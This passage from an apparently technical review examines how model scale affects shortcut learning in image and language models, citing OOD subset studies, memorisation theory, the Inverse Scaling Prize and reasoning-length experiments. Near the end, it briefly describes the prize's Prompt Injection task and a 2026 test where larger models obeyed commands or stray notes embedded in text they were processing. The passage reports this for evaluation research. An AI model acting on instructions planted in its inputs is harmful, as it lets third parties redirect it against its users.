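| Terra Incognita, wildlife photographs | 2,980 | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches | 2,804 | 250 of 3,929 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The chest X-ray models were trained on four image collections to tell whether an image showed any abnormality, and the OOD images came from a fifth. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues give correlations of 0.86 for all the images and −0.60 for the selected 55,000 in their main plot, but their detailed results list 0.85 and −0.46. The discrepancy matters little because a subset of 30,000 images had a correlation of −0.99.

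For PACS, by contrast, the researchers trained models on photographs, paintings and cartoons and tested them on sketches. Only about 6% of the sketches qualified, with a correlation of −0.30 and a standard error of 0.17, so the relation may not be negative. At 750 sketches, the correlation was zero. PACS also complicates a proposal by Teney and colleagues that mild shifts give rising lines and more severe ones give falling lines, because sketches look very different from photographs, yet few of them produced an inverse relation. *OoD Bench* (2022) separates diversity shift, where the test data have features absent from training, from correlation shift, where a feature's link to the label changes. A large diversity shift may not expose shortcuts, for instance if sketches omit the backgrounds.

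A strong overall correlation can also hide a subset with the opposite trend. In CivilComments, the correlation was 0.98 on the whole OOD set, but almost half of the comments formed a subset where it was almost perfectly negative. A dataset can therefore fail an audit based on its overall correlation and still contain a useful test of shortcut use.

### Whether the search creates its own result

Searching tens of thousands of examples for a negative correlation might turn one up by chance. The researchers' comparison with random subsets does not rule this out, because choosing a subset at random involves no search. On chest X-rays, 30,000 randomly chosen images gave a correlation of 0.85, almost the same as the full set, which shows only that using fewer images does not reverse the trend.

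The held-out models are a much better test. If the search had only exploited accidental errors by the models used for selection, new models should have shown a strong positive correlation on the subset, roughly as they do on a random one. Instead, their correlation on the 30,000 selected X-rays was −0.99. Many of the held-out models were close relatives of the ones used for selection, such as ResNets of a different depth, so the researchers also selected images using some architecture families and tested on others. This changed the strength of the chest X-ray correlations but not the conclusion. The small result for PACS is also reassuring, because a search that could produce large subsets with negative correlations from any dataset should have found one there.

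Another possibility is that the selected examples are merely hard. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues compared them with the same number of examples that models most often got wrong, and report that correlations for these were near zero and seldom negative. This is uninformative for the smallest subsets, presumably because every model got every example wrong, leaving no variation to measure. Among the larger subsets, the 7,500 most misclassified X-rays had a correlation of −0.44, compared with −0.98 for the selected ones, so difficulty could explain part of the pattern but not most of it. The comparison is less favourable on hospital 5 of Camelyon17, where the 2,500 most misclassified patches had a rank correlation of −0.74 and the selected ones had 0.26. The researchers say that using rank correlations doesn't change their conclusions, but the selected examples for hospital 5 and PACS have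 positive rank correlations at the subset sizes in the table.

Wrong labels are harder to exclude. In a task with two classes, models that recognise the true class 70% and 90% of the time will score 30% and 10% on images with the wrong label. Mislabelled images would give a perfect inverse relation between accuracy on them and accuracy on correctly labelled images. This relation would hold for new models and need not involve a shortcut. Using the most misclassified images as a control does not fully solve this, since weak models will often match a wrong label by chance.

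Tests of vision-language models that were not trained on these datasets also count against the explanation that the labels are mostly wrong. Models that scored higher on the ID images also scored higher on the selected examples, with correlations of 0.94 for chest X-rays and 1.00 for Camelyon17. If most of the labels were wrong, the better models should have scored lower on those examples. The researchers caution that this does not show that the models are robust to shortcuts, because the ID and selected images were both new to them, or possibly both in their training data. Overall, the inverse relations on chest X-rays and CivilComments appear to be real properties of models trained on those ID data, but the evidence for PACS and hospital 5 is weak.

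### How many examples a shortcut affects

The size of a selected subset overstates how many examples the shortcut harms. In the cow and camel calculation, photographs with misleading backgrounds make up 15% of the mild test set. A subset containing all of them could also include photographs with helpful backgrounds, and the large model would still score below the small one until these made up a fifth of the subset. The subset would then cover almost 19% of the test set. Many more photographs could be added if every model gets them right, because they raise all the scores together and hardly affect the correlation.

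Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75 percent of new data. The range matches the PACS and chest X-ray subsets. But a correlation of −0.30 across models does not imply that the best model on average is the worst on a subset, and even the worst model on a subset can be right about most of the patients in it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues write in one version of their abstract that the positive line "is often" an artifact of pooling dissimilar examples, and in the conference version that it "can be". The second wording better fits the varied results on the seven OOD sets.

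### Finding the cue behind a negative trend

OODSelect needs a correct label for every OOD example, so a developer cannot use it on unlabelled data from a new hospital. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) describes a method that needs only the training set. After training has converged, it applies a fixed disturbance to each training input and checks whether the prediction changes. The model uses a shared rule for examples that fit the shortcut but has to learn the exceptions one by one, so predictions for the exceptions flip far more often. Giving these exceptions more influence in training raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known. The method works only if the training data contains some exceptions. If every cow in the training set stood on grass, it would find none, but labelled OOD photographs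 of cows on sand would still expose the problem.

Neither method identifies the shortcut. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues could look for clues in the X-ray collection because it came with patient records. The share of images labelled with an uncommon group of lung-lining conditions was 68% in the selected subset and 61% overall. The proportions of patients by sex and race also differed, as did the share with support devices, such as tubes. The proportion labelled as having no abnormality was almost the same, 39% against 38%, so the search had not simply picked out one class. These differences are compatible with many shortcuts, including some that are not in the records.

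For datasets without such records, the researchers asked language and vision-language models to describe how the selected images differed. Some answers for the wildlife photographs, such as motion blur and glare, are plausible, but the answers for PACS, where every OOD image is a sketch, included extreme weather. The researchers concluded that the descriptions were not consistent or robust. Examining the models' internals is not yet dependable either. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into candidate features, have shown promise when the shortcut is simple but often find nothing useful on OOD data.

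A forecaster could still use a selected subset without knowing the cue. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues have published their subsets, and a developer could plot accuracy on them against model size. The researchers split their models at random or by architecture family, not by size, so it is unknown whether examples selected with small models would also reveal shortcut use in larger ones. Selecting examples with the smallest pilot models and testing the largest on them would show whether the inverse relation holds at larger scale. Identifying the shortcut requires an experiment on the images, such as erasing the chest tubes from the selected X-rays and retesting the same models.

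## Controlled experiments on shortcut use as model size grows

The most direct way to learn how size affects shortcut use is to choose a known shortcut and vary only the model's size. Sagawa and colleagues did this and found that larger models had lower average error but much higher error on the groups where the shortcut fails.

The experiments used CelebA, in which few of the blond people are men, and Waterbirds. The CelebA model was a ten-layer ResNet whose width ranged from 1 to 96. The Waterbirds model was a linear classifier trained on random features, which were random combinations of a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18's outputs for each photograph. The number of features ranged from 1 to 10,000.

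Training gave extra weight to rare groups by minimising the average of

(1 / p_g) × loss on the example,

where p_g is the share of the training data in the example's group. Blond men make up about 0.85% of the CelebA training set, so each has a weight of about 117. With these weights all four groups count equally, and a classifier that uses only the shortcut is right on half of the weighted data, which is no better than guessing.

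On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group error (the error on the group with the highest error) of 25.6%. Worst-group error rose with width and passed 60% in networks wide enough to fit every training example. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with 90 random features, and no classifier with zero training error did better than 42.4%. Average test error fell with size on both datasets.

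### Memorising the exceptions

The large models did worst on blond men and on water birds on land, although they classified every training example from these groups correctly. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised these examples. A small model cannot fit everything, so it reduces the weighted loss by learning a rule that works in all four groups. A large model can bring the loss on every example close to zero, and then the loss weights hardly matter. Many solutions fit the training data perfectly, and training seems to favour those that memorise the fewest examples. If the shortcut is right for most of the data, the model can use it there and memorise the few exceptions, but memorising those does not help it classify new ones.

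A simulation identified two properties of the data that control the effect. The first is the majority fraction, the share of training examples where the shortcut points to the right label. The second is how informative the shortcut is relative to the core feature, which Sagawa and colleagues define as

r = σ²_core / σ²_shortcut,

where each σ² is the variance of the noise in that feature. They used 3,000 training examples, a majority fraction of 90% and r = 100. Both features had 100 coordinates. The best worst-group error was 28.5%, from a model too small to fit all the training data, while the error of very large models levelled off at about 55%.

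The shortcut is attractive here because, by a rough count, it leaves fewer examples to memorise than the core feature does. Averaged over its coordinates, the core feature gives the wrong label for about 16% of examples, so a model that used only this feature would have to memorise about 476. The shortcut is almost free of noise, so a model that used only the shortcut would have to memorise just the 300 exceptions. With equal group sizes, there would be 1,500 exceptions, and using the core feature would require much less memorisation. With r = 1 and the original group sizes, the shortcut would be as noisy as the core feature, and a model that used only the shortcut would have to memorise about 681 examples.

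The simulation results were consistent with this reasoning. At equal group sizes the harm disappeared, and the large models had lower worst-group error than all the small ones. Small models did better than large ones only when r was 1 or more. Replacing the shortcut with pure noise also removed the harm, which is good evidence that the shortcut caused it.

Sagawa and colleagues also prove a version of the result for linear classifiers. Each input has one core feature, one shortcut feature and N noise features, useful only for memorising individual examples. When N is large, training finds the classifier with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that fit every training example by a fixed margin. Memorising an example increases this sum. For a classifier that uses the shortcut, the sum is at most a constant plus a multiple of the number of exceptions to the shortcut, while for one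 that uses only the core feature, it is at least a multiple of the number of training examples.

The theorem covers extreme data, in which the shortcut is right for at least 99.95% of examples and has very little noise. On such data, worst-group error is at least two-thirds when the number of noise features, N, is large enough. With no noise features and plenty of data, worst-group error can be below one quarter.

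### Why small pilots can miss the change

Among Waterbirds classifiers with up to 90 random features, the one with 90 had the lowest worst-group error. A developer who tested only these small models would have seen larger models do better. A line fitted to their results would have predicted an error below 26.6% for a model with thousands of features, but the measured error was at least 42.4%.

More pilot models with fewer than 90 features would not have fixed this forecast. None of them could fit all its training data, so their results reflect a compromise between fitting different groups and can't be used to predict which solution training will reach once many solutions fit perfectly. The problem can't be detected from average error either, because average error keeps improving. Once models can fit all the training data, those with better average accuracy can have worse accuracy on the rare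 groups, and the relationship between the two becomes negative and linear.

Training error on the rare groups is a better warning sign. The 90-feature classifier still got 17.7% of its worst training group wrong, so it was not yet memorising all the exceptions. A forecast should not extend past the size at which this error reaches zero unless some pilots are beyond it. Training small models on a small random subset of the data, which they can fit completely, might provide such pilots with little compute, although the subset will also contain fewer exceptions to memorise. A rise in worst-group error is easier to detect on CelebA, where the smallest network had the lowest such error, so a series of small pilots might already have shown it.

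### Other training objectives give other trends

In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) report that larger models do no worse on rare groups and sometimes do better. They used empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary training method, which minimises average loss without giving any group extra weight. They varied the depth and width of several image networks and of the language model BERT, and trained them to convergence on Waterbirds, two CelebA tasks and MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction in this task.

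The effect of model size depended on pretraining. Among pretrained models, worst-group error fell with size on Waterbirds and MultiNLI and stayed about the same on both CelebA tasks. On Waterbirds, a pretrained 152-layer ResNet had a worst-group error about 18% lower than an 18-layer one. Among models trained from random weights, size made almost no difference on any dataset.

These findings are compatible with those of Sagawa and colleagues, who also tried ordinary training and found high worst-group error at every size. The table compares the three training methods they tested.

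| Training method | Worst-group error on CelebA as size grows | Worst-group error on Waterbirds as size grows |
|---|---|---|
| Extra weight for rare groups | Rises from 25.6% to over 60% | Falls to 26.6%, then is at least 42.4% at zero training error |
| Ordinary training | Above 50% throughout | About 44% throughout |
| Equal groups, made by discarding data | Falls, reaching 15.1% in a large network | Falls |

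Ordinary training favors the shortcut even in small models, because the shortcut is right for most of the data. Upweighting examples where the shortcut fails removes this effect in small models, but not in models large enough to fit all the training data. In the linear theory, a large enough model learns the same classifier with or without the upweighting. Scaling can therefore do more harm when these examples are upweighted, because under ordinary training small models already rely on the shortcut.

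Discarding data still works in large models because it changes the majority fraction itself. Sagawa and colleagues kept only 3.4% of the CelebA training set. A large network trained on this subset had an average error of 11.1%, about the same as the 11.3% of the best small network trained on all the data with weights, but its worst-group error was much lower.

Pretraining accounts for the improvement that Pham and colleagues found on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues built all their Waterbirds classifiers on one fixed pretrained network and enlarged them only by adding random combinations of its outputs, so the larger classifiers had no better information about birds. Pham and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks, and the larger ones had probably learned better features from ImageNet, which contains many kinds of bird. Their result therefore applies to larger networks with better pretraining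 and does not isolate the effect of having more parameters for the new task.

Worst-group accuracy can be poor even if it does not fall as models grow. In experiments by Pham and colleagues, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 39.5% on Waterbirds and 58.4% on CelebA hair colour. They compare this with published results of 84.6% and 88.3% for a method that minimises the loss on the worst group and requires group labels in training.

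How the classes are balanced also affects the trend, and balancing them does not require labels for the shortcut. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, fine-tuned pretrained models to convergence and found that larger ones generally had better worst-group accuracy, but only when the classes were balanced in a suitable way. Showing the smaller class more often, or giving it more weight, made worst-group accuracy collapse during long training on CelebA and CivilComments. LaBonte and colleagues think the models overfitted to the rare group within the smaller class, which fits the memorisation account.

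Discarding examples from the larger class avoided this collapse on CelebA but made results worse on Waterbirds. Waterbirds has 3.31 land birds for every water bird, and cutting the classes to equal size also removed most of the few land birds on water. Combining the two approaches, by first discarding some of the larger class and then showing the smaller class more often, worked best on Waterbirds and CivilComments. A developer should therefore run the pilots with the balancing method planned for the large model, and train them long enough for any late collapse to appear.

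The effect of model size also depends on the measure. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) compared ViT-22B, a very large image model, with smaller models of the same kind. Simple classifiers used the models' features to predict whether people in CelebA were smiling or attractive, attributes that the dataset links to gender. The difference between the rates at which men and women received the positive label did not shrink as models grew. This did not surprise the researchers, since an accurate classifier reproduces the difference in its data. But the gap in accuracy between men and women was smaller for ViT-22B than for the smaller models. In the matched comparisons by Sarridis and colleagues, which scored models on their worst group, larger models did slightly worse.

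### Regularisation and width in theory

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse ordinary training, where no group gets extra weight. They imagine taking a picture of a boat on a blue background and replacing the boat with an object from another picture. If the model's output still leans towards "boat", it is using the background. Their measure is the covariance

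C = Cov(f(x′, s), y),

where y is the original label, s is the shortcut part of the input, x′ is the new core part and f is the model. C is zero if the model ignores the shortcut.

The first case is linear regression in which the label depends only on the core part, apart from noise. With more examples than input coordinates and no penalty on large weights, C is zero on average, because the data show that the shortcut adds nothing once the core part is known. Adding such a penalty, known as ridge regularisation, favours spreading weight across correlated inputs. Some of that weight goes to the shortcut, so C is no longer zero on average.

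A simple case shows the size of the effect. Suppose that each core coordinate has a correlation of α with one matching shortcut coordinate, and that all of them have variance 1. For large datasets, the general formula by Bombari and Mondelli then reduces to

C = α²τ / ((1 + τ)² − α²),

where τ increases with the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.9, C is 0.04 at τ = 0.01 and 0.20 at τ = 0.1. It peaks at 0.28 near τ = 0.44 and then declines, because a very strong penalty shrinks all the model's outputs. With α = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, C is only 0.03.

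Tuning the penalty for ID performance can increase reliance on the shortcut. Bombari and Mondelli prove, under further conditions, that the penalty with the lowest ID loss lies in the range where C is positive and still rising. Reliance also depends on how simple the shortcut is. They treat a shortcut as simple when most of its variation lies along a few directions, as it does for a plain blue background. In pictures of boats and trucks, they evened out the background's variation across directions to make it harder to learn. The model then relied less on the background, and its ID loss rose.

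Model size enters through a random-features network like the one that Lee and colleagues studied, with a fixed first layer and p hidden units. Bombari and Mondelli prove that when p is much larger than the number of training examples n, the network gives nearly the same predictions as linear regression with a penalty of

(2d / n) × (μ̃² / μ₁²) + (2d / p) × (λ / μ₁²).

The input has 2d coordinates, and λ is the penalty the developer chose. The constants μ₁ and μ̃ measure the linear and non-linear parts of the activation function, which each hidden unit applies to its input. The first term still acts as a penalty when λ is zero, so a very wide network uses the shortcut even without an explicit penalty. With 2,000 examples, d = 400 and a common activation function, this term is about 0.05. With an almost linear activation function, it is about 0.005, and C was close to zero in the experiment.

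The first term does not contain p, so once a network is wide enough for the theorem to apply, making it wider has little or no effect on shortcut use. This agrees with the flat trends that Pham and colleagues found for networks trained from scratch, and with LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof that extra width does not help when the shortcut is nearly perfect. A forecast from one very wide network to another could therefore be accurate. The theorem does not cover the change from networks too small to fit their data to ones that fit it easily, which is where Sagawa and colleagues found the reversal. It also assumes a fixed first layer, which excludes any benefit from learning better features.

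Regularisation has opposite effects in the two lines of work. When Sagawa and colleagues increased the penalty from 0.0001 to 0.1 while giving rare groups extra weight, large CelebA networks could no longer fit all their training data, and their worst-group error fell, though a small network still had the lowest error. On Waterbirds, the same penalty reversed the trend, and larger models did better. A strong penalty makes exceptions harder to memorise, so the extra weight on rare groups matters again. Bombari and Mondelli's regression model has no group weights, and its shortcut adds no information beyond the core part, so the penalty mainly increases reliance on a cue that the model could have ignored. A developer who strengthens regularisation between the pilots and the large run could therefore increase or reduce shortcut reliance.

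Label noise can also decide the direction, as it did when Sanyal and colleagues varied network width on Coloured MNIST.

### Shape and texture in image models

A longer series of measurements concerns whether image models identify objects by shape or by surface texture. Texture is a shortcut when it identifies objects in ordinary photographs but not in drawings or under unusual conditions. Most studies report the cue-conflict score, which is the share of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture.

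*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* reports 87% shape answers for ViT-22B, the highest score in this literature when it appeared. Most earlier models scored 20–30%, and people score 96%. ViT-22B was also trained on about four billion images, so its score does not separate the effect of parameters from that of data.

The trend is weaker in broader comparisons. Across 624 ImageNet models, *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (2023) found a correlation of 0.45 between shape preference and accuracy, so accuracy accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in shape preference. More training data does not always change the preference. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) compared two ResNet-50 networks, one of them trained on an additional 100 million unlabeled images. The network with the extra data generally performed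 better, but both gave shape answers 21% of the time. In vision-language models, *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that using a larger language model shifted shape preference by a few percentage points in either direction, with no clear pattern.

*VFA* (2024) extrapolates a trend in cue use to a specific model size. It measures the width of the band of spatial frequencies, from coarse outlines to fine detail, that a model uses to recognise objects. People use a band about one octave wide, meaning its highest frequency is twice its lowest. The band narrows as models get larger, and the fitted line reaches the human value at about 31 billion parameters. But the line was fitted to models with different architectures and training objectives. The paper also found that fine-tuning on ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes widened the band, while fine-tuning first on 22,000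 classes brought it closer to the human value. The estimate could therefore be far off for a family of models all trained the same way.

Kim and colleagues showed the weakness of the usual shape score by reducing the numerical precision of ResNets from 32 bits to 2. The networks became less accurate and worse at recognising both shape and texture, yet their shape score on cue-conflict images rose. The images are part of the problem, because standard convolutional networks that could choose any ImageNet class identified the shape in only 4% of them and the texture in 21%.

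Kim and colleagues built separate shape and texture images and scored each cue by the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the correct label among the model's guesses, so a correct label in second place scores 0.5. They tested three OpenCLIP models and three DINOv2 models, which learn from images without labels. All six scored significantly higher on shape than on texture. Within each family, the more accurate models were better at recognising both cues. Three models per family are too few to establish a trend, but the result shows that a model can get better at recognising texture while still scoring higher on shape.

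Shape cues include both local outlines and the overall arrangement of an object's parts. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested how well 86 networks recognised this overall arrangement. Neither ImageNet accuracy nor the usual shape-texture score fully accounted for the differences between networks. A model's shape score could therefore rise because the model uses local outlines better, with little change in how it uses the whole object.

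The preferred cue also varies with the subject matter. When Burgert and colleagues suppressed one cue at a time, models for everyday photographs depended most on shape, models for medical images on colour, and models for satellite images more on texture. A trend towards shape in photograph models would therefore be a poor guide to whether a larger medical model will rely less on stain colour.

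## Language models whose shortcut use changes direction with scale

A language model can pick up a misleading cue from its prompt as well as from its training data, so its shortcut use can change with size even on tasks it never trained for. Many of the best-known cases come from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) organised and reported on in *Inverse Scaling*. Inverse scaling means that performance on a task gets worse as models get better at their training objective, here predicting the next piece of text.

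Entrants submitted at least 300 test questions, with results for several sizes of GPT-3. The organisers also tested the questions on unreleased models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so entrants could not have tuned their examples to those models. Paid annotators answered a sample from each winning task and agreed with the submitted answers at least 98% of the time. Without this check, an entrant could have made almost any set of questions show inverse scaling by swapping the right and wrong answers.

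The contest drew 99 submissions and awarded 11 prizes. All the prizes were of the lowest grade because no task demonstrated serious enough practical consequences. Entrants were looking for tasks on which performance falls with scale, so these numbers don't measure how common such tasks are. McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes for the falling trends.

| Proposed cause | Winning tasks | Example of the error |
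|---|---|---|
| Memorised text overrides the prompt | 4 | Ending a well-known saying in the usual way when the prompt asks for a different last word |
| The model imitates flaws in its training text | 1 | Rejecting the valid step from "if P then Q" and "not Q" to "not P" |
| The model does an easier, similar task (a distractor task) | 4 | Overlooking the word "not" in a question |
| Correct examples in the prompt share a misleading pattern | 2 | Judging a bet by its outcome |

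### A distractor task and a misleading prompt

The NeQA task inserts "not" into ordinary multiple-choice questions. One item asks what a beagle is not a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the choices. Small models answered almost at random. Larger ones increasingly chose wrong answers such as "dog", and in many model series accuracy fell below chance once training compute exceeded about 10²² arithmetic operations. These larger models could apparently handle the question format and connect beagles with dogs, but missed the negation.

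A simple calculation shows why such a trend might reverse. Suppose that a model takes account of "not" on a share t of questions. On a share d of the rest it answers the question without the "not", and otherwise it guesses between the two options. Then

accuracy = t + (1 − t) × (1 − d) / 2.

A small model with t = 0 and d = 0 scores 50%, a medium model with t = 0 and d = 0.8 scores 10%, and a large model with t = 0.9 and d = 1 scores 90%. A developer who had tested only the small and medium models would expect the large one to score 10% or less. Testing those two models on the original questions would show how close d is to 1, but not at what model size t will start to rise.

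Hindsight Neglect is closer to the shortcuts in earlier sections. The prompt contains ten solved examples that ask whether someone was right to take a bet. The core feature is the bet's expected value, and the shortcut is whether the person won. The two agree in all ten examples. In one, a man takes a bet with a 91% chance of losing $900 and a 9% chance of winning $5. He loses, and the answer is no.

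In the final question, the bet's outcome and its expected value have opposite signs. A man has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he wins. The expected value is 0.06 × 5 − 0.94 × 50, a loss of $46.70, so the correct answer is still that he should not have taken the bet. Small models guessed, while larger ones picked up the pattern in the examples and scored below chance.

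### Recovery in larger models

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the winning tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize on Google's PaLM models, with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The largest was trained with about 4.5 times as much compute as any model in the contest. With the contest's exact prompts, as model size increased, performance fell throughout on four tasks, fell and then recovered on six, and rose throughout on one.

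The count of six is generous, because on four of those tasks, including NeQA, the largest PaLM model was still less accurate than the smallest. It therefore did worse than the smallest on eight of the eleven tasks. Accuracy recovered strongly on Hindsight Neglect and on a task about rounding numbers, but on NeQA it rose only slightly at the largest size, and four sizes are few for establishing a curve. Random variation between runs can also shape such curves. In small models trained to count, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) links a U-shaped trend to gradual shifts in the distribution of results across seeds.

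OpenAI's models changed direction even more abruptly on Hindsight Neglect. Accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% with GPT-4. A curve fitted to the first four models would not have predicted this jump. On Memo Trap, the task about well-known sayings, GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. GPT-4 may differ from the earlier models in many ways besides size, so neither result isolates the effect of scale.

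The prompt also affects the direction of the trend. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example, the four falling trends became U-shaped or flat. When the example included step-by-step reasoning, accuracy on NeQA and three other tasks rose with model size, although on one of these tasks the rise came partly from small models doing worse. Results from small models tested with one style of prompt may therefore predict the wrong trend for a large model used with another.

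A trend can also reverse for the worse, as in the contest's Prompt Injection task, where the model has to repeat or capitalise sentences without obeying any commands they contain. Loss fell up to about 10²¹ operations of training compute, as models learned to copy the pattern, then rose in every series as they began to follow the commands. The task is scored only by loss, so part of the rise could come from models becoming more confident in answers that were already wrong.

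### Newer models and newer tests

Models released in 2025 have largely solved the tasks that most directly test shortcut use. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on nine of the eleven tasks. All three models scored above 98% on the "if P then Q" task, and most results on the two tasks with misleading examples were nearly perfect. The questions had been public since 2023, so some of the improvement may come from training on them.

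McKenzie and colleagues expected prompt injection to remain a problem because language models learn from text that does not separate instructions from other material. A test in *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) supports this expectation. It gave models a task, such as translating a document, with three stray notes hidden in the text, for instance a leftover request for a particular output format. A response passed only if it completed the task, ignored all three notes and kept the format intact.

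With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the pass rate of Qwen3 models fell from 66.0% at 0.6 billion parameters to 37.6% at 235 billion. The probability gap between responses that ignored the notes and responses that obeyed them also narrowed with size. A small model may pass because it does not recognise the notes as requests, so its pass rate is weak evidence that it can tell instructions from data.

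Turning on reasoning lowered scores in the ordinary Qwen3 models of up to about 32 billion parameters, but raised them in the three that use only some of their parameters for each word. The 235-billion-parameter model is one of those three, so size and design change together at the top of the range. Further training that rewarded ignoring the notes improved robustness by up to 15.5%, which suggests that the decline with size can be avoided.

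*Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports the opposite trend in the same family. Qwen3 models became more robust to distracting material in their prompts as they grew from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with almost no difference between 14 and 32 billion. The two results are compatible if larger models are better at ignoring irrelevant information but also more likely to act on anything phrased as a request. A developer would need to know which kind of distraction matters before extrapolating either trend.

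Performance also falls with scale on some problems in ordinary benchmarks. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 such problems, which make up between 3.9% and 11.3% of each benchmark. Because the problems were selected for this result, chance must account for some of them. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) finds similar reversals on a minority of subtasks for models that read images and text. After the models reasoned step by step, the smaller model kept a clear advantage in 96 of 375 such cases, and the larger model moved ahead in 101.

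### Shortcuts planted in prompts

These tests compare models on whole tasks, which makes it hard to separate shortcut use from ability. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave each model four labelled reviews or social-media posts and created a shortcut by adding a neutral word or sentence (the trigger) to every example with one label. They then added the same trigger to test items with the other label, so a model that followed it would get those items wrong.

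When the trigger appeared in the examples but not in the test items, accuracy changed little, by at most about six points. The table averages results over four datasets for the OPT models, a family of public language models. Dividing the drop by ordinary accuracy gives a rough estimate of r, the reliance in the cow and camel calculation.

| OPT model | Ordinary accuracy | Drop with word | Drop with sentence | r with word | r with sentence |
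|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 84.1% | 8.8 points | 29.6 points | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7% | 5.4 points | 30.9 points | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| 6.7 billion | 86.8% | 9.4 points | 29.5 points | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| 13 billion | 90.0% | 18.9 points | 32.9 points | 0.21 | 0.37 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on planted shortcuts. Their averages support this for the trigger word, but average reliance on the trigger sentence hardly changed with model size. On three datasets, the sentence reduced accuracy most in the largest model, but on the fourth, a set of product reviews, it reduced accuracy least in that model. They also compared two sizes of GPT-2. The trigger word lowered average accuracy by 1 point in the smaller model and 34 points in the larger one, but the smaller model scored about 50% without any trigger, so it had little accuracy to lose.

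Extrapolating from smaller models failed for the word. A line fitted to the three smaller OPT models, using the logarithm of size, predicts a drop of about 9 points at 13 billion parameters, but the measured drop was more than twice that. Because there is only one model at the top of the range, the result can't show whether this is a lasting change or a peculiarity of that model.

### Longer reasoning and spurious cues

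Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so the amount of reasoning can also grow between a pilot model and its successor. Gema and colleagues asked models to predict students' grades, on a scale from 0 to 10, from facts about their daily lives. Hours of study correlated with the true grades at 0.73, while sleep and stress were much less informative.

Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mostly on study hours to predict students' grades. As it reasoned for longer, its predictions followed sleep and stress more closely and became less accurate. For one student with a grade of 7.3, it predicted 7.2 without reasoning and 6.7 after a short chain of reasoning about too little sleep and too much exercise.

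The effect depended on the model and on how reasoning length was set. When the researchers set the reasoning budget, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse with more reasoning, Qwen3-32B got better, and several other models showed no clear trend. When models chose their own reasoning length, most trends were flat or noisy.

Adding eight or sixteen students with known grades to the prompt removed the decline in nearly every model, because the examples showed that study hours mattered. But examples help only if they resemble the test cases. In a version with several groups of students, the typical error was 1.2 to 1.5 grade points when the examples came from a different group than the test student, compared with 0.2 to 0.25 when they came from the same group. Longer reasoning did not reduce the error when the groups differed.

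Accuracy declined more clearly on a counting task. The prompt mentions two objects, adds irrelevant probabilities, and asks how many objects there are. Claude Opus 4's accuracy was almost perfect without reasoning but fell to between 85% and 90% with long reasoning. On prompts with five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its reasoning grew longer. The researchers did not set the length of R1's reasoning in this test, so long reasoning could be a symptom of confusion as well as a cause. The Claude Opus 4 result is stronger evidence that long reasoning does harm, because accuracy also fell when the researchers set the reasoning budget.

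On the contest tasks, however, more reasoning mostly left accuracy unchanged or improved it. The weaknesses that appear with longer reasoning therefore differ from those that appeared with larger size, so a developer cannot predict one trend from the other. The developer would have to run pilots at several reasoning lengths, including the longest planned for the large model.

### Why one shortcut test says little about another

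Even a correct forecast for one shortcut may not hold for another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 models on 128 examples from MultiNLI to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other datasets. Two of these, HANS and PAWS, contain sentence pairs that share most of their words but can differ in meaning, such as "the judge thanked the lawyer" and "the lawyer thanked the judge". Word overlap is a shortcut that fails on such pairs. Chance is 50% on every dataset, and results are averages over three runs.

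| Model | MultiNLI (ID) | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7 billion | 81.6% | 51.7% | 46.3% |
| OPT 6.7 billion | 84.7% | 55.5% | 47.3% |
| OPT 13 billion | 87.3% | 57.0% | 48.5% |
| OPT 30 billion | 89.0% | 59.3% | 48.6% |
| OLMo2 7 billion | 75.1% | 52.7% | 59.1% |
| OLMo2 13 billion | 61.2% | 51.3% | 54.7% |
| OLMo2 32 billion | 87.4% | 61.5% | 66.9% |

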